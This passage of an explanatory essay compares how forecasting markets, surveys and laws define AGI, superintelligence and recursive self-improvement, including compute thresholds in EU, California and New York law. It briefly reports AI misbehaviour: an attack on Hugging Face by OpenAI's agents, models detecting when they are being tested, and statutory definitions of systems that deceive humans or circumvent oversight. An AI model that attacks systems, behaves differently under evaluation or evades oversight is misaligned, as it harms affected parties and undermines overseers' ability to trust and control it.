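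Leading models passed the 90 percent average on MMLU in 2024. The minimum of 75 percent in every subject may be harder to meet because some of the test's official answers are wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions it examined. If only a third of the official answers were wrong, a system that knew virology perfectly would score about 67 percent and fail. An administrator would presumably make allowances for such errors, so forecasters have to predict those allowances as well as the AI's performance.

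The requirement to assemble a model Ferrari is the biggest difference between this question and the others. *Levels of AGI* leaves out physical tasks, and so does Hendrycks's own later definition. A system could replace every accountant and programmer in the world without settling the Metaculus question if it couldn't assemble the model car.

The question is settled if a system demonstrates all four abilities, if its developers state confidently and credibly that it has them, or if a committee of the question's author and two AI experts decides by majority vote that it qualifies. The official date is the first day someone publicly described the system and its capabilities. So if the committee decided in 2028 that a system first described publicly in 2027 had qualified, the answer would be 2027.

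The second route applies only if the developers vouch for these particular abilities. Greg Brockman said in September that he personally thought OpenAI was "there", but his remark doesn't qualify because he didn't address the model car requirement.

### Criteria or headline

On October 30, 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for general AI was June 2033. By June 20, 2026, it had barely moved, to February 2033. Over the next five and a half months, it moved almost three years earlier, to April 2030.

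The median for weakly general AI, by contrast, moved from October 17, 2027, to June 23, 2028, between the same two dates in 2025 and 2026. It moved 250 days later in a period of 233 days. AI was improving quickly at the time, and Mollick had just counted three of the four tests as passed.

The later forecast date makes sense if forecasters were reading the question's criteria. Each month without both a certified run of Montezuma's Revenge and an acceptable Turing test was a reason to predict a later date, however good the models were at mathematics. No large company needs either result. Forecasters who considered only the headline should have predicted an earlier date.

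The general AI median is more suspect, because the big news between June and December 2026 was about mathematics, programming and computer security, while the question's toughest requirement is probably the robot. A forecaster could reasonably answer that faster AI research will soon mean better robots. But the factors that Metaculus users put forward as most important include a war over Taiwan, US regulation and long contracts for computing power, and none of the top ones mentions a robot or a Turing test. On the weakly general question, the factor with the second-most votes in October 2025 was a joke about an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna, so these factors are only weak evidence of how people forecast.

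A third Metaculus forecast gives a better reason to think that many people answer a question's headline rather than its detailed criteria. In October 2025, the median forecast for the time between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence was 32.8 months. Counting from October 2027, the forecast date for weakly general AI, superintelligence would arrive in the summer of 2030, almost three years before the median date for general AI.

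The forecasters on the different questions probably had different things in mind. Few people who sincerely expected superintelligence in 2030 would expect robots to need until 2033 to assemble a Ferrari kit, although a superintelligence could in principle exist for three years before anyone used it to do so. Combining the two answers therefore gives a timeline that hardly anyone believes. Adding medians also gives only a rough estimate, and only 332 people had answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,800 for general AI.

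The superintelligence forecast is also a forecast of takeoff speed, with takeoff timed from when a program has explored 24 rooms of an Atari game. Ajeya Cotra's complaint that the start of a takeoff is hard to pin down applies even to a definition this exact. If nobody runs the Atari test until 2029, the measured takeoff will be shorter than if someone had run it earlier, even though the machines are the same.

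Even a single, widely read set of criteria leaves a wide range of answers. In June 2026, the middle half of the general AI forecast ran from March 2029 to June 2041. Manifold's copy of the question had an expected year of about 2036, but only 23 people had traded on it, and a few very late dates can raise an expected value because it is a kind of average. News reports that quote a single date usually leave out these details.

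### Questions about what a company says

Other questions depend on whether a company announces that it has AGI, not on a measurement of AI. They are much easier to settle, because someone only has to check whether the company made the announcement.

The questions about 2025 were settled without controversy. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed* resolved No, and forecasters had put the chance of a Yes at 1 percent in late October. Polymarket's contract on OpenAI drew $358,000 in trades, and the last "Yes" shares sold for a tenth of a cent, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*.

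Traders gave 2026 better odds. Toward the end of 2025, The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI in 2026 at 11 to 15 percent. Polymarket's price was 14 cents on May 18, 2026, and Struct shows trades at about 12 to 13 cents in June. In April, OpenAI and Microsoft had removed AGI from the terms governing their license and payments. This made an announcement much less costly for OpenAI and might have raised the price, but the price stayed about the same. Traders may have thought the Microsoft contract had never been the main obstacle, or few may have been paying attention. The market had only about $9,000 available for trading, and Orrery warned that small orders could move the price.

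Kalshi's prices were higher for later deadlines. As of April 2026, *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page from the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare, through which people can trade such contracts, shows a 15 percent chance that OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027, 26 percent before 2028 and 44 percent before 2030. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* shows a 64 percent chance that at least one company will announce it before 2029. Extending that deadline by two years added 9 points. Traders apparently thought that if no company had claimed AGI by the end of 2028, one probably wouldn't do so soon after.

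Although the headline is "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?", the question is settled by when OpenAI says it has, so these percentages reflect public relations as much as technology. A cautious company might not announce a brilliant system, while a struggling one could announce AGI to impress investors.

Inside knowledge is also a problem for questions settled by company announcements, because a handful of executives decide what goes into a press release. No one has that kind of control over when a robot will be able to build a Ferrari. Kalshi's rules for the any-company contract bar trading by people with important non-public information and by employees of the news organizations whose reports would settle the contract.

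### Brockman's words under the rules

Several of Brockman's statements at the launch of GPT-6 Astra would count under some of these rules but not others. Polymarket's contract pays if OpenAI, or someone officially representing it, "announces that it has created" an AGI by December 31, 2026. Official information from OpenAI is the primary source for settling the contract, but the rule also allows "a consensus of credible reporting".

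OpenAI's president, speaking to reporters at a company briefing, is surely an official representative, but it is unclear whether he announced that OpenAI had created an AGI. He said he personally thought the company was there. When asked whether Astra marked the arrival of AGI, he said only, "I think it might be about this model," according to Axios. He also avoided calling any of this a formal declaration.

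Brockman's statement is most naturally read as an opinion from someone who declined to make an announcement, so the answer should be No. The second source in the rule makes that answer less certain. Holders of "Yes" shares would cite The Next Web's headline, which reported Brockman as saying that AGI had arrived. Holders of "No" shares would cite Axios, which reported that Astra could *eventually* be seen as the arrival of AGI. Anyone who bought "Yes" at 13 cents in June stood to make more than seven times their money if the question settled as "Yes".

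Other question writers closed more of these gaps in advance. Kalshi's any-company contract requires the announcement to "explicitly state that the company has achieved" AGI, or to use a close synonym of "achieved" such as "developed". The phrases "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" don't count. "Welcome to the AGI era" fails this test, and so does Jensen Huang's "AGI has arrived", because he didn't say that Nvidia or any other company had achieved it.

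RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) has the most careful wording. It asked about governments, and its deadline of July 31, 2026 came before Astra, but its exclusions fit Brockman well. Officials speaking in a personal capacity don't count, and neither do remarks such as "this could be AGI". A government's use of the word would settle the question, whether or not experts agreed. Competing definitions are easily mixed up, and RAND's own note on them gives DeepMind's description of an "emerging" system, one about as good as an unskilled person, as the standard for the next level up.

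By contrast, Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* accepted "statements from key executives" as evidence. It resolved No in August 2025, but people would have argued over how to resolve the same question about Astra.

| Question | What settles it as Yes | Would Brockman's words be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI | One system with all four abilities | No |
| Polymarket, OpenAI in 2026 | An announcement by OpenAI or its official representative | Probably not, but arguable |
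| Kalshi, OpenAI | An announcement by OpenAI that it has attained AGI | Probably not |
| Kalshi, any company | An explicit statement that the company has achieved AGI | No |
| RAND's rules, if applied to companies | A formal claim made in an official capacity | No |
| Manifold's GPT-5 rules, if applied to Astra | A statement by OpenAI, including by key executives | Arguable |

One Manifold user tried to combine both approaches in a market running to the end of 2027. To meet its conditions, a major AI company must announce AGI, and independent experts must broadly agree that the system performs at human level across many economically valuable tasks. The second condition prevents a publicity stunt from settling the question. If the experts and the company disagree, the market's creator will defer to reliable technology news or to Metaculus's forecasts on the same topic, which depend partly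 on whether an AI can assemble a model Ferrari.

### Markets whose author has left

Anyone can write a question on Manifold, and whoever writes it normally decides how it resolves. A user called RemNi wrote a series asking whether AGI would arrive before 2025, before 2026 and so on up to 2048, and then deleted the account. By then, 341 traders had bet on *Will we get AGI before 2026?* Its description speaks in general terms of a machine that can reason, plan, "learn quickly, and learn from experience". It sets no test for deciding whether a machine qualifies, and after RemNi left, traders could no longer ask the question's writer to clarify it.

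A moderator known as dreev took on the job of finding one and considered two candidates:

- **A very hard Turing test.** Experts in AI would question the machine for hours, with scientists and engineers as the human competitors. Manifold already used a market of this kind for the AGI countdown on its website, though the market's criteria were still a draft.
- **A "drop-in remote worker".** This is an AI that an employer could use like a new colleague who works from home.

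Dreev had bet heavily against AGI arriving in the next few years and said so. The remote worker standard seemed harder to meet than the Turing test, so choosing it would have favored those bets. Dreev leaned toward the Turing test to avoid being accused of bias, but suspected most traders wouldn't like that choice.

One commenter wrote that they had bet on No because the Turing test was a bad criterion. Another argued that by the time AGI was near, the test would give wrong answers in both directions, because judges would ask trick questions designed to catch language models and many real people would fail those too. A third pointed out that the big companies were training their models not to deceive people, so a question that depended on deception would settle a year or two late. Someone also posted the GPT-4.5 result, which might already make the answer Yes under a loose enough Turing test.

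Critics of the remote worker criterion objected that a program that replaces a human programmer on one project might never learn anything from the experience, while RemNi's description requires learning. One trader asked why the criteria needed changing just because their author had gone. Dreev answered that nobody wanted to change them, only to clarify what phrases like "learns quickly" meant. The distinction is sensible, but clarifying a vague phrase after people have bet on it still moves money (play money, on Manifold) from one side to the other.

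The market stood at about 1 percent, so the choice made almost no difference for 2026. It matters much more for the markets on 2028 or 2030, because the Turing test and remote worker criteria could be met years apart.

A smaller Manifold market, on whether OpenAI would claim or hint at AGI by the end of 2025, had the same trouble. A "hint" meant excluding a particular advanced system from Microsoft's license, so the creator had borrowed the contract's definition of AGI without knowing what it was. One trader complained that they were now betting on how a moderator would interpret the creator's or the traders' interpretation of the market. After OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their agreement in April 2026, a similar question with a later deadline would have lost its main test.

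### Two questions to the same profession

Nobody has to settle the questions in an expert survey, so they can use broader descriptions. The answers still depend heavily on the wording, as Katja Grace and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals. The survey asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047.

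Other respondents were asked when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave this a 50 percent chance by 2116.

An occupation is a collection of tasks, or perhaps one very complicated task, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see why it would take another 69 years before they could do every job. Society might want to keep human judges and nursery teachers, but the researchers asked what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of a list of exercises, while "every occupation" makes them think of an actual surgeon or plumber and everything that could go wrong.

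In the previous survey, a year earlier, the corresponding dates were 2060 and 2164. The first date moved by 13 years over a year that included the release of GPT-4, but by 69 years when the wording changed.

Those answers date from 2023 and shouldn't be read as the profession's current view. According to a more recent summary on RAND's question page, AI researchers' median forecasts moved from the 2040s in 2020 to around 2030 in 2025. The direction is believable, but the summary doesn't specify which event the researchers were forecasting, and in Grace's survey the choice of event affected the answers more than anything else.

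### Forecasting abilities instead of AGI

Some forecasters have responded by predicting particular abilities without using the word "AGI". The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a sequence of milestones, including AI that can take over a leading company's programming and AI that can replace its best researchers. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026, all the contributors expected AI that can replace the best researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a large, deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the contributor with the earliest forecast had given this milestone only even odds of arriving before 2029. In the update, the contributors also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

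Milestones like these make it easier to see where people disagree. Brockman and Gary Marcus might never agree on whether Astra is AGI, but either of them could say whether OpenAI still needs its best researchers. The milestones also matter in themselves. An AI that replaces the best AI researchers could start the feedback loop behind recursive self-improvement, whereas a program that explores 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge puts nobody in danger. A government can also prepare for one milestone at a time, since the last may come well after the first or at almost the same time.

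The Metaculus criteria are also named abilities. Anthony chose them because outsiders could check them, and hoped they would accompany general intelligence. The AI Futures Project chose abilities that would matter whether or not anyone called the result AGI, but these are much harder for outsiders to check. To know whether AI can replace a company's best researchers, you would need to see how the company works inside. Its managers might keep the researchers anyway, or hide that they no longer need them. The update's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, and such a speedup is hard to measure even with the company's help.

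The condition about a deliberate slowdown is also hard to settle. If 2027 passes without the milestone, the forecasters can fairly point to any large slowdown that happened, but someone would have to judge whether it was large enough. A prediction market would need to specify beforehand how large a slowdown counts, along with a source and a deadline.

The two kinds of forecast also influence each other. Metaculus's users list the November update among the main factors in their forecast for general AI, so some of the move to April 2030 may come from the AI Futures Project's reasoning about automated researchers. If both forecasts move earlier, the shifts shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence.

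## Terms and thresholds in law

Loose criteria can do more harm in a law than in a forecasting question, because they can cost a company millions of dollars or send a person to prison. Legislators in Europe, California and New York have avoided the problem by leaving AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement out of their definitions. They regulate models trained with more than a certain number of operations. Some members of the US Congress have instead written bills that define superintelligence, including one that would ban it.

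### Laws that count operations

A compute threshold is a set number of operations, each a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The laws count every operation used in training, however long the training takes. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, instead explains the unit, FLOPs, as "floating-point operations per second", which would measure a computer's speed.

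The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, regulates the "general-purpose AI model", which it defines as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition doesn't compare models with people, but the term is often mistaken for another name for AGI, partly because it is abbreviated GPAI. As a rough guide, the European Commission, which enforces these rules, counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. GPT-3's training took about three times that many operations in 2020, and hardly anyone would have called it AGI.

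The act places heavier duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. This defines the category by ability relative to other models, so the threshold rises whenever somebody releases a better one. Because this test would be hard to apply on its own, the act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies.

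A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model directly, a power that CSIS contrasts with the American approach. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft.

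California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models", broadly useful models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Their developers must publish a report when releasing such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The revenue threshold changed considerably during drafting, and a California Assembly committee analysis describes an amendment that would have set it at $100 million.

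The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, with separate criteria for models distilled from larger ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

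The US threshold of 10^26 operations predates both laws. CSIS traces the high thresholds in US bills to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required companies only to report on models above that level. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws still use the threshold and attach more obligations to it.

Other lawmakers have kept the same vocabulary. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. In Congress, under the text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), licensed outside reviewers would assess a "very large frontier developer". The bill defines catastrophic risk partly by thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. A court could apply that definition after a disaster without deciding how intelligent the AI was.

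### How to count to 10^25

A developer can calculate its total from the model or from the hardware, and the Commission's guidelines allow both methods. The first multiplies the number of parameters by the number of word fragments in the training data, and then by about six, because each fragment takes roughly six operations per parameter. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 33 trillion fragments, the total is

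6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 8 × 10^25.

The second method calculates the total number of operations from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. If 20,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations a second, and the developer keeps them 40 percent busy, together they do 8 × 10^18 operations a second. After ten million seconds, or about 116 days, they will have done 8 × 10^25. A developer who has booked the chips therefore knows before training starts roughly how many operations it will use.

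The laws count different computation toward the total. The EU includes work done before release to make the model more capable, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. California includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, but its definition doesn't mention artificial data. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^25 operations to have an old model write practice problems and 9 × 10^25 to train a new model on them. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 under the EU's rules but probably 9 × 10^25 under California's, which puts the new model just under the state's threshold.

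The lines compare as follows for a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations in all:

| Law or bill | Line | Who can move it | The model at 8 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states object | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The state legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology starting in 2027 | Not a frontier model |
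| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | The state legislature | Not a frontier model |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 | The Secretary of Energy, with the approval of Congress | Not an advanced AI system |

None of these answers depends on what the model can do. It would be above the EU's threshold and below California's whether it was highly capable or useless. Of the four, only the EU has a way to correct the result, because the developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

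### AGI as a subject for study

The US military's AGI provisions direct officials to study and plan for AGI, but do not regulate anyone. A 2025 Senate bill would have created an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Defense Department by April 1, 2026. According to BillTrack50, the committee's senior officials would have studied the technologies that could support AGI, its military uses and adversaries' progress, and then written a strategy for adopting it.

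Congress adopted the idea in the defense act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, but named the body the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Its work includes tracking technologies that could lead to AGI. Under the act, no company's rights depend on the arrival of AGI, as Microsoft's once did under its contract with OpenAI, so a vague definition does less harm.

Differing definitions of AGI could still make official assessments misleading. An official who adopts DeepMind's "emerging AGI" would report that China has had AGI for years, while one who adopts the Hendrycks definition would report that nobody has it. A general who reads only the summaries might think the officials disagree about China's capabilities rather than about the definition of AGI.

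### The Hawley–Blumenthal definition of superintelligence

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a Senate bill on September 29, 2025, that does define a contested term. In the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), "artificial superintelligence" is AI that has, or that someone could easily modify to have, all of three characteristics:

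1. It can enable a device or software to work "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time" in open-ended environments and toward broad objectives.
2. It can make the device or software at least as capable as people at thinking, learning and deciding "across most domains or tasks".
3. It can enable the device or software to "potentially exhibit the capacity" to modify itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", with unprecedented risks to humanity.

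The second characteristic, the one about intelligence, describes AGI. A system can meet it by matching people in most domains, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence greatly exceeds them in virtually all. The bill's preamble refers to AI advancing toward "human-level capabilities in virtually all domains", which is broader than its definition of superintelligence requires.

The third characteristic describes a form of recursive self-improvement without using the term. This form is much weaker than Yudkowsky's, since a system needs only the potential capacity to change itself, and one change doesn't have to make the next easier. The senators seem to have been interested in whether people could lose control of the system, not in how fast it might improve.

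A system on sale today might satisfy the first and third characteristics. Agents already work for long periods on loosely specified jobs, and programs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite their own code. People can disagree about whether self-modification "could plausibly" get around human oversight, but the words "potentially" and "plausibly" make the standard easy to meet. The second characteristic is harder to judge because there are still too few comparisons of GPT-6 Astra with humans. If "human" means the average adult, one could reasonably argue that a system on sale today already meets the bill's definition of superintelligence.

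Meeting the bill's definition of superintelligence would change little for a system's seller. The bill would have the Energy Department set up a testing program, and would fine developers at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part or for releasing a model without doing so. Those duties apply to an "advanced artificial intelligence system", meaning one above 10^26 operations. The definition of superintelligence matters only to the program's research, in which officials would assess how close AI was to it and draw up options for managing it, "including potential nationalization".

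The bill defines superintelligence by ability but selects models for testing by the number of operations used to train them. A system that met all three characteristics after 8 × 10^25 operations would count as a superintelligence but be exempt from the testing program. The Secretary of Energy could propose a better selection rule, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, and passing one is nearly as hard as amending the law.

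The definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" also lowers the threshold. It includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", and the words about harm to humanity apply only to the last item on its list. A chatbot that writes three paragraphs when its operator asked for two has technically caused such a scenario. The Energy Department would presumably ignore cases like this, but its count of incidents would then depend on which cases it left out.

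As of June 2026, the bill had not advanced since its introduction, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### The Sanders–Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much stronger bill on September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that their announcement referred to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) had already used the older vocabulary in March. Its findings quote the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, but the bill would stop the construction of AI data centers, which a building inspector can recognize.

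The September bill would ban superintelligence itself, and its sponsors described the target in several ways:

- Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* speaks of "machines humans cannot control".
- Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.
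- When the bill itself appeared on September 23, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported a definition covering systems that exceed human cognitive ability, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

The summary's definition again sets the threshold at AGI, or lower, because a "broad range" could be less than most. If Cappelletti's wording is exact, the sponsors had dropped "match" within three weeks, which raised the threshold slightly. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) defined the term in the more usual way, as a theoretical AI that surpasses AGI, which is also theoretical.

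The same article reported that President Trump said at the United Nations that week that he would call AI "superintelligence" from then on, because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. He added that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He was relabelling the whole technology, so anyone who adopted his usage would understand a ban on superintelligence as a ban on all AI, including spam filters.

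The bill's definition of superintelligence matters less than a second term, "superintelligence precursor characteristic". *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, explains that the term covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include hacking into computers and, according to Roll Call, deceiving humans, modifying its own functions and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

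Systems in use today very probably fit the definition. Reason points out that the sponsors said in their own September press release that current models can hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". Other traits in the definition may cover even more systems. For example, a poker program that bluffs would have a precursor to superintelligence unless the courts read "deceive humans" narrowly.

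Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. He may well intend to spare most systems, but the ban is broad enough to cover the leading general-purpose models, and possibly anyone who keeps a capable downloadable model on a home computer, since possession is enough. The bill's title suggests a narrower law than its text, because Sanders and Casar named the ban after something much more powerful than the ordinary assistants it covers. Zuckerberg similarly gave an ordinary assistant a grand name.

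Reason objects that the bill would punish systems for what they could do, not for any harm they have done. That isn't persuasive on its own, since governments ban private nuclear weapons before anyone uses one, and the sponsors compare their penalties to those for building such weapons. The better objection is that the bill doesn't say how much a model must accelerate research to do so "greatly," and an engineer ought to be able to find out beforehand whether a model qualifies. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and companies could face dissolution, and the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

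Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, it will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes first, but Casar plans to continue.

### "Ban RSI"

In early November 2026 Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X and later told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the new Congress. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. According to Reason, that bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

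Whoever drafts the skinny bill will have to choose among several existing versions of the threshold. The September bill would cover AI that either automates or greatly accelerates research. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a legal speed limit meant to prevent "full RSI". Anthropic's chief science officer wants to avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight" (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

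These would produce very different laws. The first might forbid what leading AI companies do every day. The second would not restrict them until AI had taken over nearly the whole process, depending on what "full" means. The third would let a company use AI for everything as long as people oversaw it, and someone would have to decide whether an employee who approves a thousand changes in a morning is providing oversight.

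The choice of threshold could determine whether a law already applies to a company. The day before Casar's post, METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Reason's summary, Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. A law that set its threshold at a doubling might already apply to Anthropic, but a law against fully automated research would not.

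### The same number catches fewer models

A numerical threshold such as 10^26 means the same thing to everyone and won't change meaning over time, but it can stop matching the group of powerful models that legislators chose it to pick out.

Anthropic gave the clearest evidence of this on December 4, 2026, when it said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the figure, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, not just more computing. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that in many cases the models used "considerably less", and notes that the count includes the reinforcement learning after the main training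 run.

Most of 2026's Claude models were not "frontier models" under California law, though several were at the frontier of capability. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough. A commenter replying to backslashN thought that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably did use more than 10^26 operations. This is a guess, but a plausible one, because Anthropic said "most" and not "all".

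The drift can be quick. For example, if a certain level of ability takes 3 × 10^26 operations this year and better methods cut the requirement to a third each year, the same ability would take 10^26 operations next year.

| Year | Operations needed for the same ability | Above California's line? | Above the EU's line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 year later | 10^26 | No | Yes |
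| 2 years later | 3.3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 3 years later | 1.1 × 10^25 | No | Yes, barely |
| 4 years later | 3.7 × 10^24 | No | No |

After one year the model is exactly at California's threshold, and the law applies only to models above it. The state's Department of Technology will not make its first recommendation until 2027, and the legislature would then need time to act on it.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it listed the 10^26 threshold among the areas to build on, and McCandlish now says the company regarded that number as a starting point. Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework in June 2026 and said it was more confident about some parts than others. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the framework would apply above 10^25 operations, and only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue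 or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research. It would cover the model at 8 × 10^25 operations if the company that made it exceeded either financial threshold.

A company that asks for stricter rules may be hoping to burden its competitors. McCandlish says the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most companies, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently and so has more of them between the two thresholds. This is a good answer to that concern if Anthropic is right about its efficiency, but he also says Anthropic doesn't know its rivals' figures, because AI companies keep them secret.

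IT之家 reports another of his claims, that relying on the 10^26 threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. This is hard to check because OpenAI has not said how much compute went into training the models behind the incident.

### Should a law define abilities or count operations?

The argument for basing legal definitions on abilities is that a system's danger comes from what it can do. A model that can break into a hospital's computers is equally dangerous whether its training took 8 × 10^25 operations or three times that. A threshold based on ability also stays relevant when someone finds a way to train with less computation. McCandlish thinks rules should consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a training run.

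Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that there is no good scale for AI capability on which each added unit means the same increase, as it does in degrees Celsius. A benchmark score measures something related to ability, but equal gains in the score may not be equal gains in ability. This makes words like "greatly accelerate" very hard to quantify. It is less of a problem for a yes-or-no test, such as whether a model can carry out a particular cyberattack, so a law could name specific tasks instead of general intelligence.

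Even specific tests become less useful over time. The group that does much of this work published its November findings in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A test can't distinguish between good models once they all pass it, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

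Outsiders may not see the evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually close access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from rivals. METR could publish its main conclusions, and it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A court would find it hard to convict anyone on that basis. Legislators could require companies to show regulators everything, but much of the evidence could still be ambiguous.

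An ability also cannot be measured until a system has it or nearly has it. This is acceptable in a rule about when a company may sell a model, but it is a serious defect in a ban on superintelligence, because no one could prove a violation until a superintelligence had been built.

Compute thresholds are much better on this point. In the example with 20,000 chips, a regulator could tell in the first week that the training run was on course to exceed 10^25 operations, and could check the developer's arithmetic against its chips and electricity bill. Nobody has to agree about intelligence before applying the threshold, which also covers a model whose abilities surprise its developer.

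But the threshold is only a proxy for danger, and Anthropic's disclosure shows that it has become a worse one. backslashN concludes that this is bad news for proposed international agreements, some of which rely on monitoring every chip cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If the computing power needed keeps falling, smaller clusters become dangerous too, and there are far more of them to find. Lowering the threshold helps for a while, but it also covers more harmless models, so inspectors spend more of their time on them.

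Adding a test of company size, as California and Anthropic do, spares small developers but creates a different gap. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, intends to sell nothing until it has a superintelligence. It presumably has little revenue, so California's heavier duties would not apply to it, even if it trained the largest model in the world. Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, is better because a company can't build a model that large without spending a lot.

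OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on another measure, pretraining loss. Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, responded by publishing Anthropic's own figures. Loss measures how well a raw model predicts text, so unlike a count of operations, it reflects better algorithms as well as more computing. But it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, where models learn much of their skill at programming and science, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set limits.

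Whether a law should set its threshold by computing operations or by abilities depends on what happens to a developer who crosses it. If the developer must run a safety test or publish a report, a count of operations is good enough, because a mistake wastes only some of a wealthy company's time. Most current laws impose requirements of this kind. ARI complains that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. If the penalty is a prison sentence or a permanent ban, a count of operations is too crude, and the law should name abilities that a court can establish. The EU comes closest to combining the two approaches, since it uses operations to decide which models to examine first and lets evidence about the model change the result.

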